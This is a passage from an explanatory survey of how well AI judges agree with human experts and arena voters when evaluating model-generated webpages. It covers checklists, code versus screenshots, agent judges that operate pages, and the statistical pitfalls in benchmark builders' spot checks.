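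The models agree with one another so often in pairwise comparison that they must share many of their mistakes. If two judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would give the same verdict on at most 58% of pairs (49% where both are right, plus no more than 9% where both are wrong). The real judges agreed far more often than that. Some of this is probably due to a shared reluctance to call ties. Whatever the cause, a majority vote among several such judges would correct fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

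Larger models did better, but the gains levelled off. On the clear pairs, Qwen2.5 scored 58.5% with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 75.2% with 32 billion, while the much larger Qwen3-235B reached only 76.7%. Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering scored 74.3%, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary version.

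The judges were clearly better at comparing webpages than at scoring them, but even in comparisons they fell well short of the experts, who agreed with each other on 94.0% of pairs without ties. These results only partly support the older view that multimodal judges compare well but score badly.

### What a checklist adds

For judges that scored one page at a time, replacing the rating scale with a checklist raised agreement by an average of almost ten points across the eight models in the table. It also nearly eliminated the differences between models. Agreement ranged from 53.4% to 69.7% with the rating scale, but only from 73.2% to 75.0% with checklists. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by far the weakest of the eight with the rating scale, gained 20 points. With a checklist, every judge answers the same 30 or so yes-or-no questions, so differences in how judges use the rating scale no longer matter.

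In pairwise comparison, checklists changed the average score by less than half a point, and five of the eight judges did slightly worse with them. Detailed criteria of any kind had little effect. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, scored 70.2% with the rating scale and 70.0% with no criteria in the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that models can already compare pages and gain little from instructions on what to look for.

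Although the overall average stayed flat with checklists, the eight judges' average agreement fell by about three points on games and apps and rose by about four on the mixed group of clones, simulations and other tools. A familiar site may be easier to describe in a checklist than a new game, which depends so much on how it feels to play. However, each group has fewer than 200 clear pairs, so chance could also explain differences of this size.

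Other studies give mixed evidence on checklists in single-answer grading. *BlenderWorld* (2026), which tests models on 3D scenes instead of webpages, compared judges' scores with the majority view of three reviewers on 150 pairs. For every judge, scores on broad qualities matched the reviewers more often than checklist scores did. In *The Verification Horizon*, judges marked webpages against checklists averaging 25.9 items. The judges' rankings of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons.

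### Why the code mattered more than the screenshot

Other judges, like GPT-4.1, depended more on the code than on the screenshot. In the preprint's pairwise comparisons by five multimodal judges, removing the code lowered performance by 3.1 to 8.7 points, while removing the screenshots lowered it by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

In single-answer grading, all five judges agreed with the experts more often when they saw only the code, without the screenshot, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually, but there is no sign that the screenshot helped.

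A page's code specifies its colours, fonts and spacing, so a judge can infer a good deal about how the page looks from the code alone. Even if a judge given only the code agrees with people's preferences, that doesn't show that appearance hardly matters to them.

### Why operating the page didn't help

The experts judged the pages by using them, so an automated judge that also uses them ought to have an advantage. Li and colleagues built such a judge from the agent UI-TARS-1.5. It received the checklist as a list of tasks and could take up to five steps for a simple action, such as typing in a box, and up to 15 for a complex one, such as submitting a form. A final stage turned the results into a score for each page.

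The agent judge agreed with the experts on 70.8% of the clear pairs. Models that marked the same checklists one page at a time, without operating the pages, are a fair comparison and agreed on 73% to 75%. The agent did slightly worse than a model that only read the code and required much more effort.

Li and colleagues attribute this to errors that add up from stage to stage. If 90% of checks were well written, the agent carried out 90% of those properly, and it interpreted 90% of the resulting outcomes correctly, only 73% of the checks would survive all three stages. The observed failures occurred in both planning and execution. Some checks were so general that both pages passed, or so specific that a harmless difference in design counted as a failure. In one case, the agent overlooked a "regenerate" control visible in its own screenshot and reported that the task was impossible.

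The agent was most useful for checks that require interaction. In the preprint, it agreed with the experts on 53.1% of pairs when it used only the dynamic branch of the checklist, 40.7% with only the static branch and 38.7% with only the intention branch. The last figure is probably low partly because the intention branch has fewer than four checks on average, so two pages will often get the same score and tie.

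One remedy is to have the agent make fewer decisions. *The Verification Horizon* cites the same build-up of errors as a reason to have a model plan every click in advance and an ordinary program carry out the plan and record the result. But the plan can't change when a page does something unexpected.

### Equivalent features under different names

The model judges also made mistakes unrelated to clicking, such as rejecting the "Presentation" rating because the checklist called it "Demonstration". The human evaluators considered the rating's purpose rather than its name.

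Some models handle such cases better than others. Another checklist item asked for rating "categories" in general. GPT-4.1 accepted the page's own choice of categories, but DeepSeek-R1 and UI-TARS-1.5 did not. Because the evidence is individual cases like these, it shows how the error happens more clearly than how often it happens.

Such mismatches are likely because the models that built the pages never saw the checklist and could match its wording only by luck. If two pages offer identical ratings but only one uses the word "Demonstration", a literal judge will give that page the point. Much of this luck should even out over many requests, but a model whose vocabulary resembles the checklist's could keep a small, undeserved advantage. An item that described the purpose ("visitors can rate how well the speaker presented") would make this mistake less likely.

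### Newer judges

The judges in this test are models from 2024 and 2025, and there appear to be no published results for newer models on its 654 pairs. Researchers have tested newer models on other material, with mixed results.

Chi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6% of website users' votes, excluding ties, when it saw only the code, and 69.1% when it also saw a record of an agent using the pages. The record made no significant difference for GPT 5.6 Luna. Both of Gemini's rates are below GPT-4.1's 83.5%, but users' votes are harder to match. Even the experts in WebDevJudge matched only 77.4% of them. Lei and colleagues measured correlation instead and report 0.93 to 0.96 between human scores and those of Claude Opus 4.5.

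*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) had models and three human reviewers judge whether individual steps in using complete web applications worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reviewers on about 85% to 86% of steps, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36.1%. A result that low looks more like a failure to do the task than a difference of opinion. GPT-5.2 also cost $0.093 per workflow, against $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6, so it may have done much less checking. The other three models' results are encouraging, but deciding whether a step worked is a narrower task than deciding which of two pages is better.

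The choice of judge had much less effect in *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents as they repeatedly change the same web applications. Its default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, operates each application in a browser. Replacing it with any of three other models reversed the order of only two or three pairs of agents, all among three agents with nearly equal scores. Each agent's score draws on about 1,600 browser tests, enough for many individual mistakes to average out. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that all four judges share.

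## Spot checks by benchmark builders

Li and colleagues built WebDevJudge to test judges. Most researchers who use a judge instead want to rank or train the models that write the pages, and they check the judge on a small sample along the way. These spot checks often produce much higher figures than the 70.3% the best judge reached on WebDevJudge.

Two of the checks discussed here come from benchmarks already described, *ArtifactsBench* and the video test by Dai and colleagues. *WebMMU* (2025) tests how well models answer questions about websites, edit their code and build pages from sketches. Two papers from October 2026 train models to write pages and then check the judges that score them. *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers posters, slides and dashboards written in HTML, and *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers web applications that a model builds and revises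 over several rounds. *ViDR* (Shi, Jia and colleagues, 2026) judges illustrated research reports, not webpages, but its method of checking the judge could be used on pages too.

| Check | Sample | What the raters did | Blinding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ArtifactsBench* | 280 requests, six models | Front-end engineers scored each page | Judge's scores hidden, random order | Up to 90.95% of pairs in the same order |
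| Dai and colleagues | 50 cases | Five interface designers chose the page closer to a reference video | Not stated | 86.7% agreement on average, 96% for the best judge |
| *WebMMU* | 100 pages built from sketches | PhD students and researchers scored each page | Not stated | Rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 |
| Gao and colleagues | Infographics | Annotators answered checklist questions and chose between pages | Blinded | 93.3% agreement on questions, 80.66% on pairs |
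| Dou and colleagues | 160 pairs from 40 tasks | Annotators with front-end experience compared screenshots | Model names hidden, sides random | Wins, ties and losses, but no agreement rate |
| Shi and colleagues | Research reports | Three annotators said whether the judge's scores were reasonable | System names hidden, judge's scores shown | 93.1% "acceptable" |

The last column mixes agreement rates, correlations and approval rates, so a higher number doesn't always mean a better judge.

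### From page scores to agreement rates

In the *ArtifactsBench* check, several engineers scored each page independently, and the median of their ratings became the human score. Six pages for one request form 15 pairs, so 280 requests give up to 4,200 pairs. The agreement rate is the share of pairs that the judge and the engineers ranked in the same order. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, agreement was 79.1% with no images, 87.1% with one screenshot and 90.95% with three.

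Those 4,200 pairs contain less information than 4,200 separate comparisons would, because each page appears in five of them. If the judge overrates one page, it can get all five wrong. The margin of error on 90.95% would be about 0.9 points either way if the pairs were independent, and about 3.4 points if each request counted as only one observation. The real margin probably lies between the two, so a small sample can't explain why this figure is so far above 70%.

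That figure applies to only one judge, however. With the same three screenshots, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the engineers on 79.4% of pairs and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 71.3%. *ArtifactsBench* nevertheless uses Qwen as a second judge, and reports that the two judges rank models in largely the same order, with most of the differences among the strongest models. Qwen's mistakes on individual pairs seem to largely cancel out when it scores many pages by each model.

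At first sight, *WebMMU* found a far worse judge. GPT-4o scored pages from 1 to 5 on how well they matched a sketch, and its scores had rank correlations with human scores of 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment. But a correlation of 0.4 is not the same as 40% agreement. If the two sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a standard formula converts a Pearson correlation *r* into the share of pairs that both sides would put in the same order:

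share in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

The overall Pearson correlation of 0.50 in *WebMMU* corresponds to pairwise agreement of 1/2 + 1/6, or about 67%. This is approximate because scores on a five-point scale often tie, but it is close to the 63.9% that GPT-4o achieved on *WebDevJudge*'s clear pairs when it rated pages one at a time. By the same formula, the 90.95% in *ArtifactsBench* corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96.

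*WebMMU* attributes its moderate correlations to the subjectivity of the task and treats them as support for the judge. That could be right, depending on how closely two human raters would agree. If their scores also correlated at about 0.5, the judge would be as good as another person, but if they correlated at 0.8, most of the disagreement would come from the judge.

### Why the figures are higher than on WebDevJudge

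Ties account for part of the difference. GPT-4.1's result on WebDevJudge rises from 70.3% to 83.5% when pairs that experts called a tie are excluded. Dai and colleagues asked designers which page was closer to the reference video and mention no ties, so 83.5% is the fairer comparison for their results. *ArtifactsBench* doesn't explain how it treated pairs where the engineers' medians were equal. Dropping them would have made the test easier, but if they were kept and counted against the judge, 90.95% understates how well it did.

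The pages may also differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to pick. Suppose a judge's estimate of the difference between two pages has a typical error (standard deviation) of one point. The judge will pick the better page 69% of the time when the true difference is half a point, and 93% of the time when it is one and a half points. Overall scores in *ArtifactsBench* run from 26 to 57 out of 100, and those in the video test from 11 to 79. If the human checks drew on models from across these ranges, many pairs compared a strong page with a poor one. One model in the video test produced an almost entirely blank page, which any judge with a working screenshot should mark down.

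Gao and colleagues found that their judge's scores agreed with people's choices more often when the gap between the two pages' scores was larger. Agreement rates would be easier to interpret if benchmark builders reported them separately for close and lopsided pairs, along with how often two people agreed on each kind.

A reference page removes another source of disagreement. With only the prompt "build a book review page", two designers can reasonably disagree about whether attractive covers matter more than a working review form. If they have a video of the intended page, they only have to decide which attempt is closer to it. The 96% in the video test therefore measures how well a judge recognizes similarity to a reference, and is much weaker evidence of whether the judge shares people's taste.

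A reference isn't enough on its own, since the pages in *WebMMU* also had one. That reference was a sketch, which leaves colours, fonts and exact proportions open, and GPT-4o had to turn its impression into a score from 1 to 5. The judge in the video test instead had a checklist of dozens of visible details, written from a description of the target page.

That checklist raised average agreement across three judges that saw both code and video from 64.0% (96 correct verdicts out of 150) to 86.7% (130 out of 150). The corresponding gain on WebDevJudge was about ten points for judges that scored one page at a time. A checklist probably helps more when there is a target page to describe. It may also help by breaking ties, because two pages are much less likely to have the same pass rate on 100 checks than the same overall score.

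### Choosing the best judge on the same sample

*ArtifactsBench* used its agreement rate to select the most reliable judge, then reported that judge's rate on the same sample. Dai and colleagues tried three judges with three kinds of evidence, each with and without a checklist, and the 96% in their abstract is the highest of the 18 results.

Picking a winner this way favours judges that were lucky on the sample. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the highest of their scores on 50 cases will average 93.5%. Real judges share some mistakes, which reduces the effect, but testing more combinations increases it.

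The small sample makes the problem worse. An agreement rate of 96% on 50 cases means 48 correct verdicts and two mistakes. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 91% to 101%, which is impossible, so this case calls for one that works near the ends of the scale. The Wilson interval is a common choice. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.96 + 0.038) / 1.077 = 0.927

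half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.062

The interval runs from about 87% to 99%, and its lower end is not far above GPT-4.1's 83.5% on the clear pairs in WebDevJudge. The calculation also doesn't correct for choosing the best of several judges.

The winning judge, Kimi-K2.5, may not have been better than the runner-up, Qwen3.5, which got 43 of the same 50 cases right. Even if Kimi was right in every case that Qwen was, and in five more, two equally good judges would produce a five-to-nothing split about 6% of the time. A builder would need almost 400 cases to estimate a rate near 90% to within three percentage points.

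The simplest remedy is to choose the judge on one sample and report its agreement on another. Gao and colleagues came close to this when they used 50 separate requests to develop their method for writing checklists. Annotators reviewed the checklist questions and ranked pairs of pages. The team revised the method wherever these rankings disagreed with the judge's. Once consistency passed 90%, they froze the method and applied it to 300 new requests.

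In the later blinded study, the resulting scores matched people's choices in 80.66% of pairs. The two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing, but a drop is to be expected, because repeated revision fits a method to the examples used to develop it. The 80.66% figure is also much closer to WebDevJudge's 83.5% than the headline figures of 90.95% and 96% are. This might be a coincidence, since the material was infographics, but 80.66% is probably a better guide than 96% to agreement with people on a new set of pages.

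### When the picture mattered more than the code

On WebDevJudge, GPT-4.1 lost almost ten points without the code and less than one without the screenshot. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, report that visual input mattered more than code. Without a checklist, their three judges agreed with the designers 66.7% of the time when given only video and 59.3% when given only code.

| Judge, with checklist | Code only | Video only | Code and video |
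|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78% | 86% | 96% |
| Average | 76.7% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

In this table, video leads code by an average of only four verdicts out of 150, and Gemini did better with the code. This is weak evidence that video beats code when the judge has a checklist. The contrast with WebDevJudge is still large, and several differences between the tests help explain it.

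The designers had to decide which page looked and moved more like the one in the video. The checklist covered only what a viewer could see, and the script that recorded the pages scrolled and hovered but never clicked. A page with a broken review form would not score lower if the form looked right. The experts in WebDevJudge, however, put working functions first, and code often shows whether a function exists.

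A video of the whole page and its animations also shows far more than WebDevJudge's single screenshot. With the screenshot, the judge had to rely on the code for everything below the opening view. WebDevJudge excluded pages that didn't run, but the video test kept blank pages, where reading the code is most misleading.

*ArtifactsBench* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with engineers on 79.1% of pairs when it saw only the code, 74.9% when it saw only three screenshots, and 90.95% when it saw both. The code and the screenshots therefore each supplied information that the other lacked. When the judge saw the code with written captions instead of screenshots, agreement was only 81.7%, which suggests that it had used visual details that the captions left out.

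Without a checklist, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse in the video test when they had the code as well as the video. The differences were only two and four cases out of 50, but a plausible explanation is that a judge without a checklist can give weight to code that the designers never saw.

### Blind scoring and anchoring

In a blind check, raters score the pages before seeing the judge's verdict. The engineers in *ArtifactsBench* worked this way, so their scores are independent of the judge's. The check can still go wrong if the raters are careless or the pages are unrepresentative.

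Shi and colleagues used a quicker method. Their judge, GPT-5.2, scored reports from 1 to 5 on five qualities and explained each score. Three annotators read the report, the score and the explanation, then rated the score as reasonable, partially reasonable or unreasonable. The published percentages are consistent with 96 judgments for each quality, which would mean 32 reports, each seen by three people.

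This method can lead raters to anchor, or stay close to a number they have already seen. Suppose a judge gives Page A, whose stars don't respond to clicks, 4 out of 5 for interactivity because "the star ratings invite visitors to take part". A rater who hasn't seen the judge's assessment might click a star, see nothing happen and give the page a 2, while one who starts from the judge's explanation might never click, or might decide that 4 is a little generous but reasonable.

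Even without anchoring, raters may approve scores they would not have given themselves. If they would have scored every page one point lower than the judge but tolerated differences of that size, the judge's approval rate would be 100% even though none of its scores matched theirs. The approval rate would not reveal the uniform one-point bias.

Shi and colleagues call 93.1% of the scores acceptable, combining the 69.2% labeled "reasonable" with the 24.0% labeled "partially reasonable". They used the second label when a score was mostly defensible but its explanation was incomplete or vague. Only 60.4% of the scores were "reasonable" for the use of figures from original sources, the most visual of the five qualities.

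In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4V matched the human choice in 63.6% of pairs, but annotators who reviewed its verdicts accepted 79.3% of them. Part of that gap is legitimate, because a close pair can support more than one verdict. The gap still shows how much higher a judge can score when people review its answers than when they give their own.

*WebMMU* may contain a similar contrast. Experts "validated" 91% of the judge's assessments of code edits, which suggests they could see those assessments while checking them. The much weaker correlations came from comparing scores for pages built from sketches. The tasks also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the method of checking alone.

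In approval checks, reading the judge's explanations can reveal why it makes mistakes, such as misreading an image or inventing a requirement. If raters recorded their own scores before reading the explanations, the checks would also provide scores that the explanations hadn't influenced.

### Giving raters and judges the same evidence

In most of the tests described so far, people saw at least as much of the page as the judge did, but in the test by Dou and colleagues they saw less. The judge opened each application, clicked through it and graded every checklist item from 0 to 3. The human annotators saw only screenshots of the finished page and of the stages that led to it, although many of the requirements concerned interaction.

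In one of their own examples, an application had to quote a price for a chosen number of postcards. For 499 cards, the correct answer was $344.31, but the page displayed "$344.30.9999999992724". The judge found the fault by entering that quantity. A person looking at a screenshot with a different quantity selected could not have seen it. If that person disagreed with the judge, the disagreement would count against the judge even though the judge was right.

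Dou and colleagues note that disagreements were concentrated on interaction, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly. They present this as a reason to rely on a judge that operates the page. It is a good reason for a judge to operate the page, but it also means that the human study can't establish whether the judge did so correctly.

The annotators compared applications by the new model, WebCoder-27B, with those of four other models, on 40 tasks each. The paper reports the share of wins, ties and losses, but not how often the annotators and the judge preferred the same application.

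| Opponent | WebCoder-27B wins | Ties | WebCoder-27B losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23 | 7 | 10 |

Dou and colleagues emphasize that WebCoder-27B won or tied between 72.5% and 75% of the time, but this measure counts each tie in favor of both models. Qwen3.8-27B, the model from which they trained WebCoder-27B, won or tied 67.5% of the comparisons between the two. WebCoder-27B won 13 of those comparisons and lost 10, a difference that chance could easily produce between two equal models. The same is true of its results against Claude and GPT. Only its lead over Gemini is hard to explain by chance. The judge also ranked WebCoder-27B above all four opponents, but because three of the four human results are so close, this agreement is weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

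Raters and judges also need to answer the same question. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the judge agreed with the human majority on 93.3% of individual checklist questions but on only 80.66% of choices between two pages. An average checklist had about 36 questions, so at that error rate the judge would get two or three wrong per page, enough to reverse the order of two pages with similar pass rates. People choosing between whole pages may also give some questions more weight than others, so a judge could answer every question correctly and still prefer a different page than they do.

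A high agreement rate on single questions can also be partly due to chance. If the judge and the annotators each passed three quarters of the items, they would agree on 62.5% by chance. Agreement of 93.3% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.82. This is still a strong result, but the raw percentage makes it look closer to perfect.

In *WebMMU*'s test of website understanding, the judge and the human raters agreed on 89% of answers. Most disagreements were over questions about where to click. The judge required exact coordinates, while the raters accepted a correct description of the link's location. *WebMMU* counts the judge as correct because the prompt had asked the models for coordinates. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but builders who settle such points after seeing the disagreements will be tempted to favour the judge. They can avoid this by giving raters the same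 rule as the judge before rating starts.

### Repeating the judge's work

Some benchmark builders also run the judge several times and report how little its scores change. Dou and colleagues had their judge grade 999 checklist items in three separate sessions. It gave the same grade all three times on 89.8% of them, and grades that differed by two or more on 1.4%. Dai and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times and found a standard deviation of 0.48 points in the overall score.

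Such tests measure repeatability, not accuracy. A judge that gave every page a 4 would be perfectly repeatable. If a judge overlooks the same kind of broken button in all three sessions, the tests won't reveal the error.

Repeated grading can still reveal some errors, because when the judge changes its grade for an unchanged application, at least one of the grades must be wrong. This happened with about 10% of the items graded by Dou and colleagues. Repeats can't show how many of the other 90% were also graded wrongly, so they are no substitute for human labels.

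### Validating a judge and correcting its scores

Most of these human checks don't change the published scores. Builders test the judge on a sample, conclude that it is good enough, and report its scores for all the pages. If the judge's scores are half a point too high on the sample, the published scores will also be about half a point too high.

Most of the reported figures would not reveal a judge that scores every page too high by the same amount, because this error affects neither the pairwise agreement in *ArtifactsBench* nor the correlations in *WebMMU*. Both studies collected human scores that might have shown whether the judge was too generous on average, if the raters used the same scale as the judge.

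Gao and colleagues changed their checklists in response to their annotators, but not the scores. Improving the judge before using it can reduce errors throughout the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much error remains, so they still needed the later study on new material.

Correcting the scores requires a different kind of sample. Builders need to draw pages at random from those they are reporting on and have people score them blind, on the judge's scale. They can then estimate the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores and subtract it, allowing for the uncertainty of a small sample. If the gap differs between the models that generated the pages, builders need a separate sample for each model. The 50 pairwise choices in the video test can't be used for this because they record which page was closer to the reference but not by how much.

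When a paper's main claim concerns only two models, people can check it directly, without the judge. Gao and colleagues asked whether their AesCode-32B model produced designs as attractive as GPT-5.5's. The judge gave them nearly equal scores for visual quality, 77.4 and 76.8. People then rated the appearance of both models' designs, and the average ratings differed by 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.03. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference under half a point as equivalent, so the human ratings supported the claim.

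## Comparison with the votes of website users

People who vote on an arena website judge pages they requested themselves, whereas the engineers or designers in a spot check judge pages that somebody else requested. Arena votes are far more numerous than expert labels, but noisier.

### From a request to a ranking

A visitor to WebDev Arena types a request such as "Build a simple chess game". Two unnamed models each write an app, and the visitor tries both before voting for one of them, a tie or "both bad". The procedure comes from an older site for chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that visitors to that site learn the models' names only after voting. A model's reputation therefore has little chance to influence the vote.

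Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the scale used in chess ratings, the formula is:

chance that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of Y − score of X) / 400))

LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) gave the top model a score of 1511 in January and the runner-up 1481. By this formula, a 30-point lead means the leader should win only 54% of its contests with the runner-up. The runner-up's score was based on 1,647 votes and had a margin of error of 17 points, so its rank could have been anywhere from second to fifth.

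Those scores come from Code Arena, which succeeded WebDev Arena and whose launch InfoQ (2025) covered in November 2025. Models in Code Arena work as agents that create and edit files over many steps. Arena started a new leaderboard for Code Arena because the old votes were cast under different conditions. By 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 391,241 votes on 90 models.

### What a vote measures

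Arena lists functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste among the things voters weigh. A vote reduces these to one choice and doesn't record which quality decided it or by how much. A visitor who picks Page A, the attractive book review page, might care more about covers than about working stars, or might never have clicked a star.

Voters spend little time on each website. In the sample that Chi and colleagues drew from Code Arena, the median voter took 188 seconds to try two websites, or about a minute and a half for each. The median website had 1,540 lines of code.

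Many votes also reflect whether a page ran at all. On WebDev Arena, 26% of votes were ties of some kind, including "both bad" votes, which made up 18% of all votes. Arena attributes many of these to code that failed to compile or relied on missing libraries. Repeated requests mattered less. When Arena removed them, the number of votes fell by about 40%, but only a few models swapped places in the ranking.

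Ties affect agreement with votes just as they affect agreement with experts. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which collects votes on generated 3D models instead of webpages, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 64.7% of all votes and 72.6% of those where the voter picked a winner.

Even a judge that always picked the page most visitors prefer would disagree with some votes, because visitors disagree with each other. If 80 out of 100 visitors prefer Page B, a judge that picks Page B will disagree with the other 20. Measuring the highest possible agreement for real pages would require several people to vote on each pair, but arena data normally has one vote per pair. The experts who relabelled arena pairs for WebDevJudge matched 77.4% of the original votes without ties, which gives a rough idea of the agreement a careful person can reach.

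*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which compares judges with arena votes, found that different judges tended to disagree with the same human votes, and that a majority of five judges agreed with the human votes no more often than the best single judge did. Some of the votes they disagreed with may be eccentric choices that no judge could predict, and others may reflect tastes that voters have and the judges lack. A second human vote on each pair would help to distinguish these cases.

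### Judges that see the page in use

Chi and colleagues, several of whom work at Arena, tested whether a judge predicts votes better when it can see how a page responds to use. They took 6,858 comparisons from July 2026, covering games, simulations, brand sites, data applications and three other categories. They kept a comparison only if:

- the voter had picked a winner after spending between one and ten minutes with the sites;
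- both sites used the React framework and had built successfully;
- the two sites' code differed by more than 5% of its characters.

The time limits should remove some careless votes. The build requirement removes the most obvious failures, which a judge that opens the page would catch easily, so interaction may help more on unfiltered pages than the test shows.

An agent explores each site separately and takes up to 30 actions, such as clicking, dragging or typing. Chi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing those actions. In the "iterative" version, GPT 5.6 Luna receives a new screenshot after every action and then chooses the next one. In the "one-shot" version, it reads the code and plans the whole sequence in advance. The "heuristic" version uses no model and clicks visible controls at random. Games pause while the agent chooses an action and then advance by up to half a second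 per action, so a slow agent can still play a fast game.

The judge receives the request, the code, a full-page screenshot and the record of each exploration, then picks the better site. It judges every pair twice, with the sites in opposite orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two runs.

| Evidence given to Gemini 3 Flash | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and full-page screenshot | 67.6% |
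| Code, screenshot and iterative interaction | 69.1% |

More than half of the improvement came from the screenshot. Interaction added another 1.5 percentage points, or about 100 of the 6,858 pairs, which is a small gain for up to 60 agent actions per pair.

Chi and colleagues suspect that the visual evidence did not help GPT 5.6 Luna because the model reads code well but uses images poorly. The format may also have mattered, because Gemini can take the recording as video, while judges without video input received separate frames.

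They also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, as a judge, using votes on 20,160 comparisons from before the test period. With interaction, it agreed with 70.2% or 70.8% of votes (the paper gives both figures), slightly more than Gemini. A version that saw only the interaction, without any code, agreed with 69.0% of votes.

Further experiments on games suggest that the judge benefits more from seeing that a game starts and responds than from a long test of its features. Adding a written log of the agent's actions and reasoning to the code barely changed agreement (68.7% against 68.6%), while adding video frames raised it to 70.2%. Without the code, agreement was 64.4% with the opening frame, 67.8% with the first four frames, and 69.3% with all 26, so about 70% of the gain came from the first three frames after the opening one.

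The benefit can disappear if a weak agent makes the recordings. When Chi and colleagues replaced the recordings with ones made by Qwen3.5-27B, agreement on games fell by about three points, below that of a judge given only the code. Part of the drop may be because they had trained the judge on another agent's recordings.

All of these results are close to 70%, and tripling the size of a trained judge from 9 to 27 billion parameters added only 1.3 points on games. This would be expected if noise in the votes were the main limit, but the judges could also share a weakness that greater size doesn't fix.

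Interaction helped more when the question had a definite answer. In a separate test, Chi and colleagues collected 412 requirements from sessions in which people built games with an AI agent, and found by hand-checking that 323 were broken and 89 worked. Agents that only read the code recognised 63.0% of the broken features, and agents that also played the game recognised 71.1%. Both recognised just over 90% of the working features.

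The published accuracies for this test, 77.0% and 81.6%, give the broken and working groups equal weight. Counting each of the 412 requirements equally would give about 69% and 76%. Even after playing the game, the agents missed nearly three in ten broken features.

### Reviewed votes and close scores

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *WebCraftBench*, a benchmark by Tencent's Hunyuan team. Their judge agreed with human preferences on 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3%.

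The judge is designed to find working features that earlier agents often missed. A program inserts counters into the page's code to record which statements have run. An agent then explores the page for up to 100 steps. If three actions in a row run no new code, another model reads the code that has not run and suggests what to try. This feedback raised the median share of functions that the agent triggered from 91.9% to 94.3%. The gain was modest because the agent already triggered most functions without the feedback.

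The judge scores each page only after the agent has explored it, so the agent can't limit itself to checklist items. The judge scores appearance from up to five screenshots, usability from the record of the exploration, and fidelity to the request from a checklist. Liu and colleagues put the three scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, and choose the page with the higher average.

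| Gap between the two pages' scores | Pairs | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 65 | 48 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 45 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 26 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 49 | 98.0% |

Of the 29 disagreements, 24 occurred where the scores differed by less than half a point on this scale. The judge assigned the scores, so a small gap could mean either that the pages were similar or that the judge missed an important difference. Either way, a small gap is a useful warning of possible disagreement. If people reviewed only the 65 closest pairs, a third of the total, they would cover 17 of the 29 disagreements.

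The only disagreement with a wide gap involved two Sudoku games. One had a polished page but crashed once play began, while the other looked sparse but worked. The human chose the polished game and the judge chose the working one. The case counts against the judge, although many people would agree with its choice.

**Review of the votes.** The 197 votes came from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. To remove careless votes, six annotators reviewed every vote and changed those they considered wrong, and two more people then checked a random 20%. The judge's 85.3% agreement is therefore with the reviewed votes. Liu and colleagues don't report how many votes changed or how often the judge agreed with the original votes.

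If the annotators reversed 20 votes and the judge agreed with the new verdict in 17 of those cases, it agreed with the original vote in the other three. The judge would then have matched 168 − 17 + 3 = 154 of the original votes, or 78.2%.

If the reversed votes were misclicks, 85.3% would be the better measure. But annotators who examine both pages carefully may give more weight to working features than the original voters did. The judge examines pages in much the same way, so replacing the voters' preferences with the annotators' could also raise agreement. Publishing the agreement rate before and after the review, with the reason for each reversed vote, would show how much of the increase came from correcting misclicks and how much from replacing preferences.

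The gap between 85.3% and the 69.1% from Chi and colleagues doesn't show that one judge is better, because the pages and labels differ. The 85.3% is also based on only 197 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. Running both judges on the same pairs and comparing their choices with the original votes would show which is better.

### One score or four

*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* reports a 43.3% advantage for several scores over a single one, but this figure depends heavily on how ties are counted. In its test on 200 pairs, one judge gave the screenshot and code together an overall score from 1 to 10. The other scored the screenshot for appearance and the code for quality, scored each for how well it met the request, and averaged the four results.

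| Result | One score | Four scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the voter | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| Judge gives both pages the same score | 28.5% | 8.5% |
| Judge disagrees with the voter | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| Agreement if a coin toss settles equal scores | 62.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement if equal scores are left out | 67.8% | 76.0% |

The 43.3% is a relative increase. The absolute increase is 21 percentage points, from 48.5% to 69.5%. The share of outright disagreements barely changed. Almost all of the increase came from pairs that the single-score judge had rated as ties.

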